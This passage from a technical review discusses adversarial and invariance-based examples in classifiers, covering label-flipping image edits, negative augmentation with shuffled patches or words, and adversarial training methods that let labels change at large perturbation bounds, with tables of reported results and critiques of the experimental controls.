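The program that produced the human-labelled MNIST set starts from a source image, such as an "8", and takes as its target the nearest transformed training digit of another class, such as a "3". It excludes the 20% of training digits that look least typical. It can rotate the remaining digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels in the 28-by-28 image, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.

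In the $\ell_0$ version, the program marks every pixel where source and target differ by more than half the brightness range and groups the marked pixels into clusters. The published example has three clusters, so there are eight ways to copy some, all or none of them into the "8". One of these fails to produce a "3", another produces a "3" but adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and a third changes only the pixels needed. A generative model selects the candidate, so a person doesn't have to inspect them all. Choosing a subset of clusters this way halves the average edit size.

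In the $\ell_\infty$ version, the researchers choose the target's class using a rule they found by trial and error. For example, a "1" always moves towards a "7" or a "4".

Each finished image has two possible labels, the source's and the target's, and neither is reliable. People agreed on a new label for only 21% to 55% of the automated edits, depending on the version and the bound. If a developer gave every edit its target's label, nearly half of the $\ell_0$ labels and most of the $\ell_\infty$ labels would be wrong. The source's label is wrong whenever the edit worked. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues report that, of 100 $\ell_\infty$ edits with a bound of 0.3, people still saw the original digit in 74 and agreed on a new one in 14, though the paper's table gives 21% for the second figure. Even edits made by hand succeeded only 26% of the time at that bound. A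 person therefore has to check every image before it is used for training.

### Training on 500 edited digits

Three years later, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) published the first attempt to train on such images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They used a small network with two convolutional layers. They trained one copy on ordinary MNIST, then continued training a second copy with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3, on 1,000 attacked images at a time.

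Ten people labelled 500 of the program's edits, and the most common answer became the label. This required no minimum agreement, so some labels may have had little support. At the success rates above, only about 105 to 275 of the 500 images would be true label-flipping examples. The others would show their original digit or nothing clear. The researchers also prepared 500 edits with what they call algorithm-defined labels.

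They used the edits in two ways. In sequential training, they continued training a finished network on the edits alone. In simultaneous training, they started from the undefended network and combined the 500 human-labelled edits with 1,000 freshly attacked images in every round.

The tests used all 10,000 ordinary test images, 100 test images attacked with PGD at 0.3, and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand. An answer on the edited digits counted as correct if it matched the human label.

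| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under sensitivity attack | Correct on hand-edited digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Undefended, then edits with algorithm-defined labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarially trained, then edits with algorithm-defined labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Undefended, then edits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
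| Adversarially trained, then edits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Undefended, then simultaneous training with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

#### What the algorithm-defined labels were

The two rows with algorithm-defined labels have very poor results, probably because the labels are wrong. Rauter and colleagues define an algorithm-defined label as "the label of the starting input". The program starts from the source image, so this would be the label that the edit is supposed to make wrong. An "8" turned into a "3" would enter the training set as an "8", and the network would learn to make an invariance error.

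The results fit this reading. The undefended network tends to classify the edited digits as people do, so the old labels conflict with its predictions, and retraining on them greatly reduced its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network already gave many of the edited digits their old labels, so retraining had less to change, and clean accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 92.0%. After retraining, both networks agreed with people on little more than a quarter of the hand-edited digits.

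Rauter and colleagues conclude that the earlier algorithm does not determine labels correctly. But Tramèr and colleagues never relied on it for labels; they asked a panel instead. If the edited images did keep their source images' labels, the two rows are not evidence against training on correctly labelled edits.

#### Sequential and simultaneous training

With human labels, sequential training made the undefended network slightly worse on both ordinary and hand-edited digits. It raised the adversarially trained network's score on edited digits by 9.1 percentage points but lowered its score under sensitivity attack by 36.8 points. All three of that network's scores moved towards those of the undefended one, so it may simply have been losing the effects of its adversarial training. Retraining on 500 ordinary digits could have had the same effect. Rauter and colleagues did not include that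 control, so the gain cannot be credited to the edits.

Simultaneous training did better. Compared with adversarial training alone, it gained 13.1 points on edited digits and lost 9.9 under sensitivity attack, with almost the same clean accuracy. To decide whether this is a good exchange, Rauter and colleagues let $\psi$ be the share of attacks that are invariance attacks and average the two scores accordingly:

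$$R(\psi)=\psi\,R_{\text{inv}}+(1-\psi)\,R_{\text{sens}}.$$

At $\psi=0.43$, simultaneous and adversarial training tie:

$$0.43\times71.0+0.57\times79.0\approx75.6,\qquad 0.43\times57.9+0.57\times88.9\approx75.6.$$

At $\psi=0.898$, simultaneous training ties with no defence at all:

$$0.898\times71.0+0.102\times79.0\approx71.8,\qquad 0.898\times80.0+0.102\times0\approx71.8.$$

Between these values, simultaneous training scores highest. Its lead is largest near $\psi=0.80$, where it scores about 73% and the other two score about 64%.

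A fixed $\psi$ makes sense if the proportions of the two kinds of attack are known. An attacker who can choose will use whichever kind works better, so the relevant measure is then a network's lower score. That score is 71.0% for simultaneous training, 57.9% for adversarial training and zero for the undefended network, so simultaneous training is best by this measure too.

#### How much the result can bear

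Simultaneous training reduced the harm from adversarial training but did not eliminate excessive invariance, since the undefended network still agreed with human labels on more of the edited digits (80.0%, against 71.0% for the simultaneously trained network).

Even the first of these statements is uncertain. With 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 80% for the 71% score and 48% to 68% for the 57.9% score. The 13-point gap is about two standard errors. A score of 57.9% cannot be a count out of exactly 100, so it must be an average or come from a different number of images. The scores also varied widely during training. After 923 rounds the network reached 87% under sensitivity attack and 76% on edited digits, which would be a much better combination than the final result. But picking the best round by its test scores would exaggerate the benefit, and a fair choice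 would need a separate set of labelled edits.

Another doubt is that some of the hand-edited test digits may not have changed class. Tramèr and colleagues report that people saw a new digit in 26% of the edits of size 0.3 and 88% of those of size 0.4. If the 100 test images were 50 of each, only about 57 had changed class, and a network that ignored every edit could have scored up to 43%. The difference between 57.9% and 71.0% would then be a larger share of the range above 43%, but it would rest on fewer images.

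A program made the training edits and a person with a pixel editor made the test edits, which strengthens the design because the network could not do well merely by recognizing patterns specific to the program. The study's most important omission is a control in which the extra 500 images are ordinary digits. Without it, the gain on edited digits might come from mixing any images without PGD noise into adversarial training. Labelling is also laborious, since 500 training examples required 5,000 judgements if each of the ten people saw every image.

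### Photographs with one object removed

The MNIST program does not work on photographs, so researchers need an image generator to make the change and a way to determine the new label.

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, used a task in which the edit determines the new label. Their networks answer questions about photographs by choosing from 3,000 possible answers. When the question is how many giraffes there are, removing one giraffe lowers the correct answer by one, so nobody has to label the edited photograph. They kept only photographs in which the number of objects outlined in an existing dataset matched the answer people had given. A generator then erased one object and filled in the background, if the object covered less than a tenth of the picture and did not overlap with others of its kind.

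They also made nuisance edits by erasing objects irrelevant to the question, which leaves the answer unchanged. Three people checked nearly 5,000 of these edits, chosen from those that had changed at least one network's answer, and all three accepted the original answer for 91% of them.

An answer to a counting question was inconsistent if it was not exactly one less than the network's answer for the unedited photograph. Agarwal and colleagues compared networks that they had fine-tuned on real photographs alone with networks fine-tuned on real photographs and both kinds of edit:

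| Network | Inconsistent, real photographs only | Inconsistent, with both kinds of edit | Accuracy, real photographs only | Accuracy, with both kinds of edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without attention | 83.8% | 59.58% | 43.65% | 43.94% |
| With attention | 77.74% | 52.71% | 50.87% | 50.45% |
| Modular | 77.13% | 51.91% | 50.67% | 50.61% |

Inconsistent answers fell by about 30%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning with only the answer-changing edits reduced them by about 40%, but accuracy fell by 1 to 4%. Including removals of irrelevant objects may have prevented a shortcut. Erasing an object can leave traces in the picture, and if the training images contained these traces only when the count had dropped, a network could learn to subtract one whenever they appeared. The same generator made both kinds of edit, so in the combined set the traces don't indicate whether the answer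 has changed.

These networks are old and were poor at counting to begin with, and more than half of their answers remained inconsistent. The measure is also broader than invariance error, because an answer that changes from four to seven is marked inconsistent, just like one that stays at four. Still, this is the clearest evidence outside MNIST that the two kinds of augmentation work better together.

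### Label-flipping images from newer generators

Diffusion models have since made photographs much easier to edit, and a survey, *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation* (2024), describes methods that add edited images to a training set to make classifiers more robust. Much of this work varies only nuisances. In *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (2024), for example, Li, Togo and colleagues use a language model to rewrite a photograph's caption, perhaps moving the scene from a mountain to a beach, and an image generator to edit the photograph to match. They then fine-tune the classifier on the edits that expose its weaknesses. They filter out any rewritten caption that would change the class, such as from "carrot" to "turnip". This suits their purpose, but it excludes the images that would teach a classifier to notice a change of class.

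Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, produced label-flipping images for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A diffusion model generates an image of the new class while an extra term at each step pulls the result towards the original. For each dataset, they made 200,000 edited versions of 10,000 training images, two per image for each of the ten classes.

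When they tested classifiers on these images, networks adversarially trained with larger $\ell_2$ bounds were more likely to give an edited image its old label. This extends the MNIST finding of Tramèr and colleagues to colour photographs. On SVHN, adversarial training failed completely at bounds of 0.5 and above. Many images edited into another class were at a distance of about 1 from their originals, so a change of 0.5 to each could produce the same image. Yeats and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the failure, and the toy problem also predicts failure when the gap between classes is too small for the bound.

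The researchers judged the quality of the edits by whether an undefended classifier recognized the intended class, which it usually did. No human panel checked the labels. This makes the comparison between undefended and defended networks somewhat circular, because any edit that fooled the undefended network would have looked like a bad one. The researchers also report that some SVHN edits failed.

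The obvious next experiment is to add such images to adversarial training with their new labels, as Rauter and colleagues did with 500 digits. Yeats and colleagues did not try this, and no one else seems to have published results as of late 2026.

The closest work is on models that handle both images and text. For *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) produced 64,392 training examples in which an edit changes one object, attribute, count or spatial relation in an image, and the caption changes to match. They fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images to captions, and Idefics2, which answers in text. Both improved on a range of tests of fine detail, and CLIP also improved at ordinary image-caption matching. In their benchmark, a model has to match two almost identical images to two captions, which it cannot do if it ignores the edit. They did not measure robustness to sensitivity attacks,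 so it is unclear from their results whether the new sensitivity reduces it.

Automatic checks removed 75% of the generated images. People then checked the images meant for the benchmark. Only 26% passed the first stage, and most of the others failed because they looked unnatural. Of those that passed, a fifth later failed because the edit was unfaithful or had changed something else. The training images did not go through these human checks, so some of their captions are probably wrong.

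Newer image editors produce far fewer images that have to be discarded. For *MinCU* (2026), Mu, Wu and colleagues generated about 13,800 edited photographs with Nano Banana 2, a Google image editor. An automatic check removed about 12.5%, and about 15% of the rest failed a human check in which two annotators both had to rate the image as excellent. That left more than 10,000 pairs of original and edited photographs, over 8,000 of them for training. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) provides another 50,000 examples of minimally different images. A shortage of images is therefore no longer the main obstacle to repeating the MNIST experiment on photographs. But the models in *MinCU* receive both images at once and have to describe and locate the difference, whereas a classifier has to assign the edited image to its new class without the original for comparison.

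## Training on images with the class content destroyed

Making a label-flipping example requires producing a convincing image of another class and confirming its new label. A label-destroying example requires neither and takes almost no effort to make. A program damages a training image until it no longer shows any class, and the network is trained not to give a confident answer. Training on scrambled "8"s can make a network unsure about scrambled digits, but it can't teach the network that changing a few pixels can turn an "8" into a "3". Even a network that is unsure about every such damaged image could still make many invariance errors, because the definition of those errors excludes inputs for which the oracle returns $\bot$.

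### Shuffling, rotating and infilling patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector that includes its position, and lets all patches exchange information even in the early layers. Some researchers had suggested that this exchange helps transformers to recognise the overall structure of an object. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested this by destroying the structure in three ways:

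- Shuffling moves the patches to random positions.
- Rotation turns each patch independently by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Infilling covers the centre of the image with patches from its border. In an image of 24 × 24 patches, for example, it can replace the central 12 × 12.

The transformer that Qin and colleagues studied most, ViT-B/16, classified 84.1% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. After they shuffled blocks of 32 × 32 pixels within each image, it still assigned 57.8% of the images to their original class, where chance is about 0.1%. Blocks of 24 pixels, which don't line up with the network's own 16-pixel patches, reduced this to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the fixed patch grid explains part of the transformer's insensitivity, though smaller blocks also destroy more of the picture.

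A ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled images with their original labels reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet images, 5 percentage points below the ordinary network. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, its accuracy was about 17 points lower than the ordinary network's, a drop of nearly half. The features that survive shuffling are therefore nearly sufficient for classifying ordinary photographs but much less reliable when the style changes.

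### Whether the class content is really gone

Qin and colleagues describe most of the transformed images as hard for people to recognise, but did not run a human study. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, later showed 20 people shuffled photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 everyday categories. When the photographs were cut into a 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76% of their usual accuracy, compared with 28% for a ResNet-50 with basic training and 62% for one with a modern training recipe.

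This is a problem for the training method because Qin and colleagues also used a 6 × 6 grid when they fine-tuned on shuffled images (64-pixel blocks in 384-pixel images). People may still have been able to recognise the object in many of these "destroyed" images, at least as a dog if not as a keeshond. Typical ImageNet images would probably be harder for people to recognise when shuffled, because Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a network had classified with high confidence. Still, training a network to be unsure about a recognisable image teaches it to make sensitivity errors.

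*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) reports that transformers generally stay more accurate than convolutional networks under blur and strong grid distortion. Their higher accuracy counts as excessive invariance only where people can no longer recognize the class.

### Two losses on a three-class example

Qin and colleagues call their method negative augmentation. For each training image $x$ they make a damaged version $\tilde x$ and add a second term to the cross-entropy loss, with a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. One version of the term asks for equal probabilities on the damaged image, and the other pushes the probabilities for the clean and damaged images apart:

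$$\mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}=-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(\tilde x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{apart}}=-\big\|p(x)-p(\tilde x)\big\|_2.$$

Suppose there are three classes and the network gives the clean image probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The two terms then depend on its prediction for the damaged image as follows, where lower is better:

| Prediction for the damaged image | Uniform loss | Pushing-apart loss |
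|---|---:|---:|
| Original class, (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 1.61 | −0.12 |
| Unsure, (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Another class, (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 2.62 | −1.27 |

The uniform loss is lowest when the network is uncertain. The pushing-apart loss rewards a different answer, since it is lower when the network confidently predicts a wrong class than when it is uncertain.

After training with either loss, the networks' accuracy on the transformed images fell to near chance, and Qin and colleagues conclude that the networks now behave like people. But accuracy alone cannot show whether a network is uncertain about these images, because a network that confidently labeled every shuffled magpie a teapot would also score near zero.

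They also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representations of images from the same class together and pushes those of other images, including the damaged ones, away. They recommend this version because it most consistently performed best.

### Gains and cost

The tests were ImageNet, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers mislabel), ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other damage) and ImageNet-R. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/16. Rand-Augment is a standard method that varies images without changing their class.

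| Pretraining data and method | ImageNet | A | C | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 million images | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with rotated patches and uniform loss | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| 1.3 million images, Rand-Augment | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| The same, with rotated patches and uniform loss | 79.3% | 8.1% | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| 14 million images, Rand-Augment | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
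| The same, with shuffled patches and pushing-apart loss | 84.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

Negative augmentation helped at both scales without reducing clean accuracy in these comparisons. The gains with large-scale pretraining are small but seem real, since results varied little over four training runs. More data had a far larger effect, raising accuracy on ImageNet-R by almost 16 points. However, with Rand-Augment and the smaller dataset, shuffled patches and the pushing-apart loss lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.0% to 22.6%.

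The method needs no new labels, but the network processes twice as many images. To check whether this alone explained the gains, Qin and colleagues doubled the baseline's batch size (the number of images per update) while still training for 300 passes through the data. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 76.0%. This rules out the larger batch as the explanation but not the extra computation, because the control processed no more images than the original baseline and made half as many updates. A baseline trained for 600 passes would have been a fairer comparison.

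### Better accuracy under shift or fewer invariance errors?

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R contain unusual or corrupted images that still show their labelled class. They therefore do not measure invariance errors, and neither do the distribution-shift tests of generative classifiers.

The closest evidence on invariance errors comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the texture fell from 71.7% to 66.5% with rotated patches and the uniform loss. If people classify these images by shape, this suggests slightly less excessive invariance to shape. But Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline, and fills the background. People in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which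 may have favoured shape.

A stricter test uses *visual anagrams*, which are pairs of images that contain exactly the same patches, arranged to show two different objects. A classifier that ignores the arrangement has to give both images the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that the best transformers on this test were trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text, and that purely supervised transformers of comparable accuracy did worse. There seem to be no published results on this test for a network trained with negative augmentation.

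### Deleting words until the prediction changes

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had earlier applied the same idea to text. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to the model, as long as the model's answer stays the same. One model, asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a paragraph of text, gave the same answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

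Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to be accurate on ordinary inputs and unsure on reduced ones, by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_y(x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(p(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. In the three-class example, the prediction (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) has an entropy of 0.64 in natural units, against a maximum of 1.10 for equal probabilities. Like the uniform loss, this objective is best satisfied by complete uncertainty.

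They tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about an image (VQA). After fine-tuning, they reduced the inputs again and asked people to do the tasks with the words that remained:

| Task | Words left, before → after | Human score on reduced inputs, before → after | Model score on ordinary inputs, before → after |
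|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| SNLI | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 (mean of three classes) | 85.7 → 85.7 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 | 61.6 → 61.5 |

The fine-tuned models needed more of the input to keep their answers, and people could make more sense of what was left. The improvement was clear on SQuAD but slight on SNLI, where the fine-tuned model still kept its answer with about two words of the second sentence left. Fine-tuning on inputs with randomly deleted words did not help, so in this experiment the training examples had to target the model's own weaknesses.

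A similar problem occurs with images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, keeping those that mattered most to a network. The network classified the remaining pixels as accurately as the full images, scoring 94.8%, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on the same pixels. Damaged images that reveal a flaw in one network may therefore be of little use for training another. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly dropping parts of the input during training, partly reduced the problem.

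### Shuffled words and other kinds of damage

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues generated up to 100 random word orders for each sentence pair in MNLI, another dataset for the same task as SNLI. For 98.4% of the pairs, the language model RoBERTa predicted the correct label for at least one order. Entropy training reduced this share to 32.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 90.8%.

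The score of 32.8% suggests that the model gives nearly all shuffled inputs the same label, which is correct for about a third of the pairs. If it guessed afresh for each word order, it would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. This measure cannot show whether the model is confident in that label or very unsure and leaning slightly towards it. Shuffling also does not always destroy the meaning, since one of two experts labelled 58% of a sample of shuffled pairs correctly, well above chance.

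*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested whether a model trained to detect one kind of damaged sentence also detects others. It added an "invalid" class so the model could answer $\bot$, and damaged sentences in nine ways. People judged between 80% and 100% of each kind incomprehensible. A model trained only on shuffled sentences detected 99.9% of reversed ones but just 33% of those with half the words deleted. In the other direction, a model trained on sentences with deleted words detected 94% of shuffled ones. Training on all nine kinds raised detection on MNLI to 97.1%, but accuracy on undamaged sentences fell from 87.3% to 85.4%.

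Qin and colleagues report no comparable figures for training on one patch transformation and testing on another, so it is unclear how far the uncertainty extends to images destroyed in other ways.

### Successors in models that combine images and text

Recent work applies both approaches to models that answer questions about images. These models can ignore the image entirely. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 answered more questions correctly when the image was left out without notice than when the model was told that the image was missing and asked to guess.

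In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a loss related to the pushing-apart loss, rewarding the model during reinforcement learning for assigning different probabilities to its answer when much of the image is masked. Relative accuracy gains ranged from 4.4% to 17.5%, though the largest was over a baseline whose training had collapsed. Unlike the distance that Qin and colleagues used, which cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, this measure of difference has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it until its performance collapses. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues penalize entropy, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues did. *CPPO* (2026) adds a second altered image that keeps the relevant information, and trains the model to keep its probabilities for that image close to those for the original. *Perception Without Engagement*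 (2026) applies a similar pushing-apart term to video.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, instead train models to say that the image does not support an answer. They pair each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still answered as if it had the right image, and how often it failed to answer when it did have the right one:

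| Images used in training | Answers on blank | Answers on wrong, same domain | Answers on wrong, other domain | Failures on right image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

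Training on blank images solved the problem for blank images and almost nothing else. Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as carefully matched ones, unlike the randomly deleted words in Feng and colleagues' work. The main drawback was that the model trained on all four kinds failed to answer more than a fifth of the questions for which it had the right image. It also declined to answer more often as the right image became blurrier.

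## Adversarial training that lets the label change at large perturbations

Two methods published in 2022 change adversarial training so that it no longer requires the original label for every attacked image when the perturbation bound is large. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training softens the label on images that seem to be turning into another class. Sensible adversarial training stops each attack before the network changes its prediction. Both preserve more clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, but they use the network's own predictions in place of the oracle's, and no published work has tested either method on images that people have relabelled.

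### Where the standard objective demands an invariance error

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst edit within the bound:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the edit and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss. The label $y$ is always that of the unedited image.

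Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, illustrate the consequence with a unit square whose left half is class 0 and whose right half is class 1. Suppose that 60% of the points belong to class 1 and that an attacker can move any point by 0.1. The true boundary at 0.5 gives no errors on clean data, but the attacker can push every point between 0.4 and 0.6 across it, so the robust error is 20%. Moving the boundary to 0.4 mislabels 8% of the clean points but lowers the robust error to 16%, because the attacker can no longer push any class 1 point across it.

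The boundary at 0.4 therefore scores better under the objective. If a class 1 point moves from 0.55 to 0.45, its true class becomes 0, but the classifier with this boundary still assigns it to class 1. This is an invariance error caused by the objective.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe a CIFAR-10 image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 16/255. The model is still trained to classify it as a frog. They judge that edits of up to 8/255 are invisible on this dataset, but that edits change the apparent class of some images at 16/255 and of many at 32/255.

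The conflict gets worse as the network becomes more robust. In a toy problem that Addepalli and colleagues borrow from earlier work, one strong feature matches the label 90% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. If there are 900 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a variance of 1, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 against the label makes this classifier almost always wrong, even though the strong feature is unchanged. A robust classifier uses the strong feature instead, so an attack on it has to change the feature that matters to people. Attacks on robust networks therefore tend to produce images that resemble another class.

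### What a larger bound costs

Addepalli and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four existing methods, at bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. TRADES keeps the predictions for clean and attacked images close together, AWP adds small worst-case changes to the network's weights, and FAT stops an attack soon after it succeeds. AutoAttack and GAMA are strong attacks used for testing. Each cell gives the accuracy after training at 8/255, then at 16/255:

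| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Under GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 81.12% → 64.93% | 48.58% → 46.21% | 15.77% → 26.73% |
| TRADES | 80.53% → 75.30% | 49.42% → 35.12% | 19.27% → 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% → 71.63% | 49.87% → 40.55% | 19.66% → 15.92% |
| FAT | 84.36% → 75.27% | 48.14% → 47.34% | 15.18% → 22.93% |

PGD training gained 11 points at the larger bound but lost 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES and AWP lost accuracy everywhere, even under attacks of the size used in training.

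Label conflict cannot explain all of this loss of clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, reports that N-FGSM, an existing fast method, has a clean accuracy of 87.40% at a bound of 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. The drop from 4/255 to 8/255, where the edits are invisible, is about as large as each of the later drops. Kim and Wang suggest that many networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. Higher clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed label conflicts.

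### Why metamers improve while decisions get worse

Adversarially trained networks have more recognisable metamers than ordinary ones, even though they make more invariance errors. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer approached those of another. The result still looked like the first photograph when the network was an ordinary ResNet-50, but it looked like the second when the network was adversarially trained, even if the second photograph's class was absent from the training data.

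Feather and colleagues confirmed the improvement with human participants for five adversarially trained vision models. Training on random noise of the same size did not produce the same improvement. Robustness alone does not seem to explain it either. Two modified networks were about equally robust, but the one with filters against sampling artefacts had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

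Studies from 2025 add some exceptions. Lukas and colleagues found that groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other classifiers recognised poorly, while those from groups of robust convolutional networks were recognisable. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that roughly preserve a network's score for a class but differ as much as possible from a reference image in a chosen layer. In a test, 25 people recognised images from a network trained with an $\ell_2$ bound more easily than those from an ordinary network. This advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference in a deep layer, where it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. Images from training with an $\ell_\infty$ bound did not show this decline, but they were tested only on other networks, not on people.

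This is consistent with the finding that adversarial training makes final decisions more invariant within the bound. In the square example, suppose that a hidden layer passes both coordinates on unchanged. Any two different points then have different activations, so the layer has no metamers. The classifier still makes invariance errors between 0.4 and 0.5, because the last step puts the boundary in the wrong place. Tramèr and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the classification, not the feature layers.

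Both effects may arise because small pixel changes move a robust network's activations only a little. Engstrom and colleagues found that they could not bring a robust network's activations for one photograph close to those for another unless they allowed edits much larger than the training bound. A metamer therefore has to contain the visible features of its target, which makes it recognisable. But when small pixel changes turn a "3" into a "5", the activations may also move too little to change the network's decision.

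Recognisable features can also be the wrong ones to rely on. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) notes that the robust features learned from CIFAR-10 strongly associate green with frogs. An image reconstructed from such features might look convincingly like a frog, even though the network would still classify some other green animal as a frog.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

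Addepalli and colleagues divide the images within the bound into those that keep their human label and those that change it. Ideally, a network would keep its prediction on the first group and change it to match the new human label on the second. People can't label attacked images during training, so the method uses two kinds of attack, each meant to produce one of the groups.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation bound starts at 4/255, stays there for a quarter of the training, and then rises steadily to 16/255. Until the bound reaches 12/255, training is close to ordinary TRADES with AWP. The network learns to predict the correct label on the clean image and to make the same prediction on the attacked one. The last quarter of training alternates between two kinds of step.

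The first kind uses a label-preserving attack, which maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta).$$

LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares two images by their activations in a neural network. The penalty discourages edits that make the image look different, and its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The standard version of LPIPS, which uses a normally trained AlexNet, did not separate the two groups of attacks, but a version that uses an adversarially trained network did. The method therefore computes the distance with a running average of the weights of the network being trained. The network then learns to make the same prediction on the attacked image as on the clean one.

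The second kind of step uses a label-changing attack. It finds an edit $\hat\delta$ within a still larger bound, 24/255, and clips it to the current bound to obtain $\tilde\delta$. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for $x$, the target for the clipped image is

$$\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8. The idea is that the larger edit shows more clearly which class the image is turning into.

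Suppose the network makes these predictions for the frog, with $\alpha=0.8$:

| Class | Clean image | Edited within 24/255 | Target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frog | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76 |
| Deer | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 |

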